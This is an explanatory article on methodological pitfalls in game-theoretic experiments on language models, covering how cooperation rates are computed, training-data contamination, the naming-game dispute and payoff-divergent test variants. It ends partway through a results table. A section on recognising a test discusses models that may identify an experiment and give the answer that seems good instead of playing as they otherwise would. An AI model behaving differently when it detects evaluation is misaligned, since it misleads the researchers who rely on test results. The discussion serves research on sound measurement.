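# Methodological pitfalls in game-theoretic experiments on language models

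## What does a language model's cooperation rate measure?

In the early 2020s researchers began having large language models play games that economists devised to study people. A large language model, such as GPT-4, Claude or Llama, is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The researchers describe the rules in writing, ask for a move, and count the answers. Many of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma or a related game, and the main result is a cooperation rate, the share of recorded decisions in which a player chose the cooperative action.

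Two cooperation rates often count different kinds of decisions or come from different kinds of games. Comparing a language model's rate with a rival model's, last year's, or that of students in a laboratory can therefore be misleading, even though all of them are percentages. Explaining the differences takes some game theory and a close look at how the software produces the number.

### The prisoner's dilemma

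Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without talking. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, the condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Common values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the table below, the first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row.

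| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row scores more by defecting either way, so defection is a dominant strategy, and the same is true for Column. Two players who care only about their own points will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

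The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story about two arrested accomplices whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, but the game began as an experiment. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it one hundred times in a row to find out whether people would settle on the Nash equilibrium. The two players did not, but John Nash objected that play over a hundred rounds did not show what would be rational in a single one.

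His objection also matters for language models, because some experiments have a model play one round and others have it play many. A round is one simultaneous choice, and a game is a sequence of rounds between the same players. The choice recommended in game theory depends on the horizon, which is how many rounds the game lasts and whether the players know that number.

Suppose a game has five rounds and both players know the fifth is the last. In round five, neither player can reward or punish the other later, so they face an ordinary single dilemma and both defect. Both can foresee this in round four. Nothing they do in round four will change round five, so they defect there as well, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round one. This reasoning is called backward induction, and it implies that fully rational players never cooperate in a game with a known last round.

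People do cooperate in such games, and not necessarily because they are confused. The argument holds only if each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain, and so on, so a small doubt is enough to break it. If one player thinks the other might be following tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move), cooperating until near the end can be the profitable choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

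When players don't know which round is the last, backward induction cannot start, and cooperation can be an equilibrium even for perfectly rational players. Suppose the game continues with probability p after every round, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever (a strategy called grim trigger). A player who keeps cooperating has an expected total payoff of 3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p). A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when p is 1/2 or more. For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), so in a game that pays 10, 8, 5 and 0, the threshold is only 0.4.

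Constant defection is also an equilibrium at any value of p. When the horizon is known, theory predicts zero cooperation under strong assumptions, so a cooperation rate of 60% departs from that benchmark. When the horizon is unknown, there is often no single benchmark to compare that rate with.

### Four other games

In a public goods game, each player in a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number greater than one but less than the number of players, then divides it equally among them. Everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each player gets back only part of each unit they contribute themselves, so the selfish choice is to give nothing. The game is in effect a prisoner's dilemma with many players, except that players choose how much to contribute, so a researcher who wants a cooperation rate has to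 decide how large a contribution counts as cooperation.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

In the 11–20 money-request game, each of two players asks for a whole number from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also receives a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is safe, 19 is the best reply to 20, 18 is the best reply to 19, and so on down, so researchers read a request as a sign of how many steps ahead the player has thought.

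In a naming game, players meet in pairs and each picks a name from a shared list. Both gain if the names match, and no name is better than any other. Researchers use the game to study whether a population settles on one convention without anyone imposing it.

Only the prisoner's dilemma has a cooperative action that needs no further decision by the researcher, which probably explains some of its popularity.

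### From a prompt to a percentage

In the third round of a five-round game between two models, for example, the researchers' software assembles a prompt, the text that a model receives. The prompt contains the rules and payoffs, both players' moves in rounds one and two, the question, and usually an instruction about the form of the answer. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the software must resend the history each time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for such code, which builds the prompts, processes the answers and tracks the state of play.

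The model's training data may contain the prisoner's dilemma, its textbook analysis or even the results of earlier experiments. Because of this contamination, the model may recall a move when the researchers hoped it would calculate one. Its choice can also depend on the prompt's wording, even on the order in which the two actions are listed. Some wording is deliberate, as in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, where Guo (2023) prompted GPT-4 to pretend to be a human with particular features, including either "fairness concern" or "selfishness".

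The harness then sends the prompt to the model, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, here to a model on a company's servers. The request specifies either a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version such as the gpt-4-1106-preview that Guo used, or an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version while the researchers' code stays the same. If the researchers use an alias, repeating the experiment a month later may test a different model. Using a snapshot avoids this only for as long as the provider keeps it available.

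A language model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every candidate token, and the software draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and "cooperate" scores one unit higher than "defect". The model then cooperates 73% of the time at temperature 1, about 88% at temperature 0.5, and every time at temperature 0, where the software simply takes the highest score. The same model with the same prompt therefore has three different cooperation rates. Published studies use temperatures this far apart. Guo used 1, while Akata, Schulz and colleagues used 0 in *Playing repeated games with large language models*.

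At any temperature above zero, repeating the whole experiment with the same settings will generally produce different moves. If the experiment is run only a few times, the average cooperation rate may depend a good deal on chance.

Some replies contain more than a move. Guo's prompt asked for a brief explanation before the decision, and developers train reasoning models to generate intermediate text, sometimes thousands of words, before they answer. The final action then depends on the text the model happened to generate. But an explanation can justify a choice without describing what produced it.

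The harness has to turn the model's reply into an action. Akata and colleagues made this easy by asking for a single token, F or J, in place of the words "cooperate" and "defect". Longer replies need a parser, which searches the text for the decision. If the parser finds none, some programs fill in a default action, which then looks like the model's own choice. Once the harness has both players' actions, it looks up the payoffs and adds the round to the history, including any mistakes. If it wrongly records a defection in round three, the other player sees that defection in round four and may retaliate.

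Once the last game is over, the researchers average the recorded choices, and they still have to decide which choices to average.

### Five rounds, three rates

In self-play, every player is a copy of the same model. An invented example is a self-play game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Round | Copy A | Copy B | Points for A, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
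| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | defects | defects | 1, 1 |
| 5 | defects | defects | 1, 1 |

The two copies made ten choices, and four of them were cooperative, so the cooperation rate over all rounds is 40%. Both copies cooperated in the first round, so the first-round rate is 100%. That was the only one of the five rounds in which both cooperated, so the rate of mutual cooperation is 20%. A paper could report any of these three rates as "cooperation".

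The first-round cooperation rate comes closest to measuring a model's starting disposition, because the model has not yet seen anything of its opponent. The rate over all rounds combines that first move with everything that followed from it. The mutual cooperation rate describes the pair and measures how far the two players escaped the dilemma. Here each copy earned 10 points, compared with the 15 it would have earned if both had cooperated throughout.

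The overall cooperation rate equals the share of rounds with mutual cooperation plus half the share of rounds in which only one player cooperated. In the example, that is 20% plus half of 40%. The gap between the overall rate and the mutual cooperation rate therefore grows with the share of rounds in which only one player cooperates, and it can be large in real data. When Guo paired a "fair" GPT-4 with a "selfish" one for 100 games of five rounds, 18.9% of choices were cooperative, but both players cooperated in only 2.2% of rounds. In a third of rounds, just one player cooperated. Guo reports that in round one the fair player almost always cooperated and the selfish player mostly defected, so a first-round rate would have been near one half.

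Guo's data also show how far a rate depends on the opponent. Two fair players cooperated in 99.4% of their choices. Yet when a fair player had cooperated in one round and its opponent had defected, it cooperated in the next round only about 2% of the time. The model and its instructions were the same, and the rate went from nearly total to nearly nil according to what the other side had done. (All of Guo's pairings are self-play, since GPT-4 sat on both sides and only the instructions differed.)

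One way around this is to fix the opponent's strategy. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) matched each model against players that cooperated at random with a set probability, which they varied from 0 to 1. For each round, they calculated the share of 100 repeated games in which the model cooperated, then averaged these shares over the 100 rounds. This produces a curve with one cooperation rate for each level of hostility, which holds far more information than a single point. Because all the games have the same length, averaging over games first or rounds first gives the same result. The order would matter if some games ended early at random, because pooling all decisions would give longer games more weight.

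### What researchers use the rates to claim

Computer scientists had tested GPT-3 on single-shot games by 2022, and repeated games followed in 2023. Guo ran 700 games, 300 of them prisoner's dilemmas, over five days in November 2023. Akata and colleagues circulated a first version of their study that year and published it in a journal in 2025. It covers 1,224 games from six families, played by five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All of these models are several generations old, so their cooperation rates are evidence about method more than about any system in current use.

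Researchers often make claims about a model's disposition based on how it plays. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, and they describe it as unforgiving and selfish. Those words fairly describe its moves, but it is harder to establish that they describe a trait. GPT-4 knew that the game had ten rounds, and backward induction prescribes constant defection in such a game, as Akata and colleagues point out. Its refusal to cooperate after the defection could therefore reflect either a grudge or a correct calculation.

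GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when the probability that the game would continue changed, which counts against the idea that it was reasoning about how long the game would last. But it started to cooperate again when a sentence added to the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. The label "unforgiving" therefore describes GPT-4's behavior under a particular prompt.

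Researchers also use the games to rank models, by points in some studies and by cooperation in others. Akata and colleagues ranked models by points, as a share of the most a player could have earned. GPT-4 came first overall with 0.854 and first in the prisoner's dilemma family with 0.871, and its score in the prisoner's dilemma came largely from defecting. Fontana and colleagues compared how often models cooperated. They found Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 more cooperative than people and took this as a favourable sign about the models' values, while Llama 3 struck them as more exploitative. Frequent defection would raise a model's rank by points but lower its rank by cooperation. Either ranking is reasonable, so "performs well in the prisoner's dilemma" can mean that a model earns many points or that it cooperates often.

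The most ambitious use is to forecast what people would do. Guo proposes GPT as a complement to human subjects, partly because its offers in the ultimatum game resembled people's. GPT proposers with a fair persona offered about 40% of the money, which matches the average in a survey he cites of 37 papers on human players. But proposers with a selfish persona offered about 30%, and Guo mentions a community in the Peruvian Amazon where people offered 26% on average. With two personas to choose from and human averages that vary this much, some match was likely. A match would be more impressive if a researcher had fixed the persona first and then predicted the offers of a population not yet studied.

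Human cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma also vary with the game. Fontana and colleagues, reviewing the laboratory evidence, note that people cooperate more when the game is likely to continue and when the temptation is only slightly larger than the reward. There is therefore no general human rate for a model to exceed. "More cooperative than humans" has to mean more cooperative than particular people who faced particular payoffs and a particular horizon, and the comparison is only as good as the match between their game and the model's.

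## Does it matter that models have read about these games?

A large language model almost certainly has information about the prisoner's dilemma from the huge collection of books, papers and web pages it was trained on, while a student in an economics experiment may never have heard of the game. Researchers use the word "contamination" for several different effects of this earlier exposure.

A model may have learned the name and theory of a game from its training text. Given the rules of the ultimatum game, it can then name the game and repeat the textbook advice to responders. It may also have learned how people have played. For example, responders reject about 16% of offers on average, a figure that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) took from a survey of human experiments. The model may also reproduce that play,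 rejecting a low offer because rejection tends to follow low offers in its training text, regardless of the payoffs in the prompt.

A model could know the theory and the human results and still work out its move from the payoffs. Its reading changes what a cooperation rate measures only if it reproduces a move it has read about instead. This is hard to detect, because a recalled defection and a calculated one look identical in the data.

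Recall can also raise or lower the cooperation rate. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, a model that reproduces the textbook solution will defect, while one that reproduces the behavior of human subjects will often cooperate. Researchers therefore can't correct a contaminated rate by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Whether a model has read about a game matters when a researcher claims that the model reasons strategically, that it would cooperate in an unfamiliar situation with the same incentives, or that its play predicts what people would do. It doesn't matter if the researcher only wants to know what the model does with one particular prompt.

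### Why filters miss these games

A common way to look for contamination is to search the training text for long runs of words that also appear in a test. This works reasonably well for a mathematics exam, where each question has a fixed wording and one correct answer, but a prisoner's dilemma prompt has neither. The researcher writes new instructions, picks new payoffs and calls the actions F and J, so the search finds no match, even though textbooks describe the same game structure. To remove the game itself, a developer would have to delete a good part of the training text on economics, political science and evolutionary biology. Bin Tareaf notes that existing detection methods target static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, rather than interactive experiments.

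Textbook games are also unusually easy to recognise, since their rules fit into a paragraph and the order of the payoffs is enough to identify them. The literature on language models gives models further exposure to these games. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues explains the prisoner's dilemma and then reports how Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played it, so a model trained on that book could learn how earlier models behaved.

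*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies from 350 papers, provides the best measure of how often models recognise such experiments. For its September 2026 version, the researchers gave the studies' instructions to six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and asked each model to infer the aim. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. They did best on strategic games, failing to identify the aim in 4.8% of cases for bargaining games, 8.8% for public goods games and 22.9% for games of cooperation and trust. They failed in 36.7% of cases for coordination games, but there were only eight such studies.

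In a pilot with older models, the recognition rate was 50.8%, and the researchers conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the different mix of studies. The researchers also told the models to infer an aim, which is easier than noticing one unprompted during a game.

### The dispute over the naming game

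The most detailed argument about contamination in a game experiment concerns the naming game. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had populations of Llama and Claude models play it in random pairs. Each prompt described a 100-round game with "Player 2", in which both players gained 100 points if they picked the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt did not mention that the software kept changing the partner. The populations still settled on a shared name, and the researchers called this the spontaneous emergence of a convention.

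Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, proposed a more ordinary explanation, that the models may converge because they are reproducing what they have read. Their premise is that the training data probably include the research on coordination games. They argue that the models recognise the prompt as such a game and know that players should repeat a successful choice and that play tends to converge. By "observationally equivalent", they mean that the outcome would look the same under either explanation.

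To show that the models had this knowledge, the researchers used a recognition probe, a question put outside the game about which known game or study the instructions describe. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any existing model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked its classifications by hand. Most of the models identified a coordination game and gave the right move, but they were worse at predicting the global outcome.

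These answers are weaker evidence of memory than they seem. Someone who had never studied game theory could work out from the rules that, after a match worth 100 points, both players should do the same thing again. A correct answer shows that the model can analyse the game, but not whether it did so from memory or by reasoning on the spot. The wording of the first question also strongly encourages the model to name a theory. Without an unpublished game for comparison, it is hard to know how often models would claim to recognise a game they had never seen.

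Barrie and Törnberg also objected to a rule in the software. After a successful match, the code cuts a player's list of candidate names down to the one that worked, which they argued makes later agreement on that name trivial. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. It helps two players agree, but different pairs may settle on different names, and the experiment studies how a whole population then comes to share one.

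On whether the models were recalling published research, they pointed out that GPT-4.1's answer to the probe described two players who "lock in" to their first successful choice. They also asked eight models, five times each, whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population, and all 40 answers were "a single player". Most research on the naming game involves large populations, so a model relying on that research should have mentioned one. Also, if every pair locked in to its first match, the population would never agree on one name.

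This makes it unlikely that the models were following a remembered story about populations. But they could still have recalled advice about individual interactions. A model could learn from textbooks to repeat what works and switch after repeated failures, and the population might converge if each model applied that advice to whichever partner it met. Simple programs with no training data also converge in the naming game. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence of either recall or a special social ability in language models.

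The reply is stronger for collective bias. Models that showed no preference for any name when tested alone formed populations that chose some names more often than others, and the strength and direction of the bias differed between models. Knowing the theory of coordination games would not lead anyone to expect this, because the payoffs are the same for every name. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B sometimes agreed on one name and then drifted to a stronger one with no outside push, even though models asked about the game recommend keeping a name that works. The bias may well come from training, but a leaning towards a particular name is different from a memory of published results. Listing the names in the same order for everyone can also create a shared preference.

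Flint Ashery and colleagues also planted small groups of players that always chose a different name, and these committed minorities could overturn an established convention. If the models had only been following the advice to stay with the winning name, they should have ignored the minority, so they do respond to what happens during the game. The argument against recall still has a weakness, because experiments on committed minorities in human groups have been in print since 2018. The reply cites the models' similarity to those results in its favour, but recall would produce that similarity too.

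Bin Tareaf's later results are more useful here because they differ from the human ones. In the human experiments, a convention tips once the committed minority reaches between 21% and 25% of the group. He could estimate a tipping point for seven of his twelve models, all of them small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Two tipped at 20% and five needed 30% or more. However, each player saw only its own last few interactions, so a model could hardly have used knowledge of the human figure to reproduce it.

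In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues correctly argue that recognising a game does not show that a model used that knowledge when it played. The recognition probe doesn't show that the knowledge went unused either, and they concede that the question is difficult to test conclusively. Barrie and Törnberg are right that convergence alone cannot distinguish recall from coordination, but collective bias and spontaneous switching need an explanation other than recall, as Flint Ashery and colleagues point out.

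However, the reply's defence does not extend to most of the other games in this literature. The reply explains that the naming game was chosen partly because knowing about it doesn't tell a player which name to pick. It contrasts the naming game with games that have a clear optimal strategy and games with a well-known irrational outcome, such as the ultimatum game. A footnote reports informal trials of the ultimatum game in early 2024, in which most models, when asked, claimed to have based their choices on the existing literature. The trials were unsystematic and models' reports about themselves are unreliable, but the footnote is a notable admission from researchers on this side of the dispute. The prisoner's dilemma has both features, because it has a famous recommended move and a long record of people not making it.

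They argue that models in the prisoner's dilemma play neither like typical people nor like rational players, citing a study by Fontana and colleagues that Aiello co-wrote. But the literature on the game contains many conflicting examples, and a model that imitated several of them could end up with an unusual mixture.

### Does recognition predict behaviour?

Barrie and Törnberg doubted that disguising a game would help, since a model would probably still recognise its structure. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried disguising two classic experiments. Their platform rebuilds published studies of human subjects, has models take part, and analyses the answers with the original statistical methods. Its main score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that the model and human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists.

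One of the two experiments was Joshua Knobe's 2003 side-effect study, which found that people tend to call a harmful side effect intentional and a helpful one unintentional. The other was the 1995 trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return. Liu and colleagues made two new versions of each experiment. The paraphrased version kept the same people, quantities and answer options, and the anonymised version replaced names with generic descriptions. They ran every version, including the original, three times on each of four models, for a total of 72 runs. The average score for the side-effect study fell from 0.968 to 0.924 with paraphrasing and 0.916 with anonymisation. For the trust game, it fell from 0.352 to 0.321 and 0.345.

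The changes are small, so memory of the exact wording probably explains little of the models' performance. But a model could still recognise the game from its structure and numbers, which the disguises left in place. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a study of mathematics questions, distinguishes two kinds of edit. A paraphrase may cause errors in a model that has memorised a question's wording, while a small edit that changes the meaning reveals whether a model keeps giving the old answer. Liu and colleagues only paraphrased, because altering the experiment would have left them without human results to compare. A stricter test would change a game's payoffs so that the familiar answer is no longer the best one.

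They also ran a recognition probe on two of the models, asking whether each could name the original authors or the type of experiment.

| Model | Side-effect study: recognised | Side-effect study: score | Trust game: recognised | Trust game: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

Recognising a study was neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its result. GPT-OSS-120b almost never identified the side-effect study but reproduced its result nearly perfectly, while both models usually identified the trust game and reproduced it badly. Two models and two experiments are too few to estimate how recognition and replication are related in general. A model may also have learned a finding without being able to name the paper. Bin Tareaf used a similar probe on the models he tested and found that recognition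 predicted none of the behaviour he measured.

Liu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that memorisation would raise the scores, so the low scores count against it, and they point out that the famous strategic games replicate worst, with an average of 0.343 compared with 0.464 for social psychology. This assumes that the models remember how people played. In the trust game, standard theory says that a selfish receiver returns nothing and a selfish sender who expects this sends nothing. A model that had learned and followed this analysis would be badly contaminated and would still get a low score. Low scores are therefore evidence that the models aren't reproducing the human results, but they don't rule out that the models are reproducing the theory.

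In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) more directly measured the gap between knowing human results and reproducing them. They described 30 social experiments to eight models and asked in which direction each intervention would change people's behaviour. Then they had the same models act as the participants. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the opposite direction. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 as a predictor and 0.453 as a participant, and the other seven also did worse as participants. On the seven tasks from behavioural and experimental economics, the models averaged 0.839 as predictors and 0.300 as participants.

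The same paper gives an invented example of how this can happen. Suppose a quarter of players believe cooperation will benefit them under one rule, and three quarters believe so under another. People cooperate only if they expect to benefit, so their cooperation rate rises from 25% to 75%. A model might have the same beliefs as people under each rule but cooperate every time, perhaps because its developers trained it to be helpful. Its rate is then 100% under both rules, so the effect of changing the rule disappears even though the model understands the situation.

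Zheng and colleagues also gave GLM-5.3 the knowledge directly. As a participant, it scored 0.413 when its prompt included historical material from the classic studies and 0.520 when its prompt included its own prediction. Neither score differed significantly from the original 0.453, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out an improvement of more than 0.2. Having the human results in the prompt therefore does not by itself make a model reliably reproduce them. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the contamination worry, in which a model looks up what people did and copies it.

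### Human subjects have studied game theory too

Barrie and Törnberg themselves raise the objection that people also arrive at experiments with prior knowledge. They cite a 1991 paper by John Carter and Michael Irons and write that economics students are more likely than other people to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games, which they call a human form of data leakage.

Comparing a model to a student who has studied game theory works up to a point. A student who learned in a lecture that defection is the dominant strategy and now defects is still a defector. Similarly, if training has given a model a habit of defecting in situations like this one, that habit is a fact about the model. All of a model's behaviour comes from training of some kind, so it makes little sense to look for a disposition that is independent of what it has read.

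The effect of knowing a game beforehand is harder to measure in language models than in people. With human subjects, researchers can ask who has taken economics, recruit people who haven't, and compare the two groups. They can't easily obtain a copy of GPT-4 that is identical except for never having encountered game theory. Repeating the experiment doesn't help either. A sample of a hundred students might include only a few who know the game, but a hundred runs of one model all share the same training, so averaging them doesn't reduce the contamination.

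The comparison with economics students also fails when a model stands in for people, because a student's choice is still an observation of a person. A model that repeats what human subjects did in a published experiment adds no new evidence about people, however closely its results match theirs.

### Recognising a test

Recognising the prisoner's dilemma is different from recognising that one is in an experiment. A model could identify the game and try to score points, or it could treat the prompt as a test of its character and cooperate because that seems to be the good answer. In the second case, its cooperation rate might not carry over to a business negotiation with the same incentives but no sign of an experiment.

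Psychologists have long worried that human subjects, too, may guess a study's purpose and behave as they think the experimenter wants. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 experiment by Martin Orne in which the effect appeared only among subjects who could state the hypothesis. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. Awareness of a test therefore doesn't prove that behaviour changed.

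The 2026 evidence that language models recognise games is much better than the evidence that they play differently as a result. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words while the model reasoned about its next move against tit for tat. The words "strategy" and "behavior" and a Chinese phrase for "some players" kept appearing, which the paper takes as a sign that the model recognises an economic game. But these words would also fit a model that was just following the rules of an unfamiliar game. The example comes from a single round, with no comparison to a model that failed to recognise the game.

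The audit in *The PIMMUR Principles* comes closer to testing behaviour. It repeated five published simulations after fixing six design problems, including that the models could guess the purpose, and the original effects often vanished or reversed. But the fixes also gave the players more varied profiles, a lasting memory and less leading instructions, so we can't tell how much of the change came from hiding the purpose. Zheng and colleagues made a cleaner change by adding information to GLM-5.3's prompt, and it had no clear effect. However, their score only records whether an intervention moved behaviour in the same direction as in people, so the score would stay the same if a model cooperated much more or much less in every condition.

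## How can an experiment tell recall from calculation?

An experiment can separate recall from calculation only in a game where the two lead to different moves. In a single round of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, both can lead to defection.

An experiment can distinguish recall from calculation by using a payoff-divergent variant, a familiar game with payoffs changed so that the well-known answer no longer scores best. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 5 points and mutual defection gives each 1, and that when only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 2. Cooperating now scores higher whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 2 against 1). A model that still defects isn't following the payoffs in the prompt, possibly because it remembers the usual answer.

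The researcher also has to decide whether to test for recall of the theory or of human play. In the altered game above, where the payoffs now favor cooperation, a model that repeats the textbook answer will defect. But a model that imitates human subjects will often cooperate, so this variant would usually fail to distinguish it from a model that calculates.

### Four versions of each game

Bin Tareaf built this idea into SILICA, the software he used to test twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He ran each game in four versions, labeled C0 to C3.

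| Version | What changes | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C0, the original | Nothing | How the model plays the familiar game | Whether it recalled or calculated its moves |
| C1, a new cover story | The story and the names of the actions | Whether play depends on the wording | Whether a model that plays the same way recognised the structure or worked out the answer |
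| C2, new surface and numbers | The wording and the size of the payoffs | Whether play depends on familiar figures | The same, because the familiar answer still fits |
| C3, divergent payoffs | The incentives | Whether the model follows the payoffs | Why it fails, if it fails |

Some studies stop at the equivalent of C1. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) omits the game's name and any mention of prisoners from its prompts, and calls the actions Blue and Yellow, so that recognising the game doesn't bias the model. But a model can still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs.

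A change of wording is more informative when it does alter play, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) showed in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They had four open-weight models play 50 rounds against copies of themselves and removed the game's familiar features one at a time. They first deleted a sentence that revealed the equilibrium, then replaced the named game with a neutral task. Next they doubled every payoff and added one, which leaves the payoff ordering and the equilibrium unchanged. Finally, they renamed the actions Circle and Square. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

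| Condition | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium hint removed | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions renamed | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Llama 3 8B defected almost constantly when the game was named, but cooperated 51% of the time when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task. The 51% is imprecise because the runs varied widely, but a player calculating from the payoffs would have had no reason to change its behaviour. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the model's defection depended on recognising the game, which is close to what we would expect if the training data were contaminated.

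The behavior of the three larger models is harder to explain by recall. They kept cooperating until the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" were removed, but the textbook advice associated with those words is to defect, and human subjects don't cooperate 100% of the time. A simpler explanation is that "cooperate" sounds like the good option in almost any text. A model can therefore ignore the payoffs without remembering anything about the game, and changing the wording cannot show whether it recalled the game or just favored the word that sounded good.

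The models in this test also had to reply with only an action. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let Llama 3 70B reason step by step in the named game, it switched from always cooperating to almost always defecting. A test that does not let a model reason before answering may miss calculation the model can do.

Changing only the size of the numbers has a similar weakness. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes no difference to a player who wants as many points as possible, yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that most models moved further from standard strategies such as tit for tat as the stakes rose. This counts against pure calculation, but it doesn't show that the models were recalling anything. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), where the payoffs were penalties, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to pursue the largest penalties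 with the numbers cut to a tenth and the prompt in Vietnamese. The model seems to have misread the payoffs.

### Offers between 30 and 40

The ultimatum game is the best worked example of a C3 test. One player offers the other a share of 100 points, and in the original version both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Human responders tend to reject offers below about a third of the total.

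In C3, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points. A responder who wants the most points should now reject every offer below 40 and accept every offer above it, while at exactly 40 the choice makes no difference. The table compares this strategy with the two things a model might remember.

| Offer | Calculation | Remembered human behaviour | Remembered textbook advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
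| 10 to 25 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 33 or 37 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 45 or 50 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Calculation and human behaviour lead to different responses only for offers between roughly 30 and 40 points, so a model that rejects 20 and accepts 50 could be calculating or reproducing human behaviour. Low offers can still catch a model that repeats the textbook advice to accept any positive amount, but Bin Tareaf mainly wanted to know whether models keep the human threshold, and testing that required offers between 30 and 40.

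He didn't get offers in the range at first, because the responder was playing against a copy of itself and saw only the offers that the same model chose to make. Seven of nine models never faced one in the range. The models' average offers in the original game suggest why. Three models averaged 20 to 22 points, the other nine averaged 40 to 60, and none averaged in between. Better play wouldn't have solved the problem either, because a proposer who understood the new rule would offer 40 or slightly more.

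Bin Tareaf therefore removed the proposer and gave every responder the same offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games at each. He ran these games once with the original payoffs and once with the 40 points for rejection. The rejection rate at each offer shows the model's threshold, the point where it switches from rejecting to accepting.

The threshold is much more informative than one overall score. Bin Tareaf also calculated the share of decisions that agreed with the payoffs, and his general rule counts a share of 70% or more as following them. But a responder that always rejected offers of 30 or less and accepted offers of 33 or more, as if it remembered the human threshold, would disagree with the payoffs only at 33 and 37. If accepting 40 counts as correct, it would agree with them on seven of the nine offers, or 78%, and would therefore count as following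 the payoffs. A responder that rejected every offer would be right on six of the nine. Bin Tareaf recognises that indiscriminate rejection can inflate the score and reports the thresholds as his main result.

### What the twelve models did

| What happened when rejecting began to pay 40 | Models |
| --- | --- |
| The threshold was where the payoffs put it | R1-Distill |
| The threshold rose | Qwen3-14B (from 25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (from 33 to 40) |
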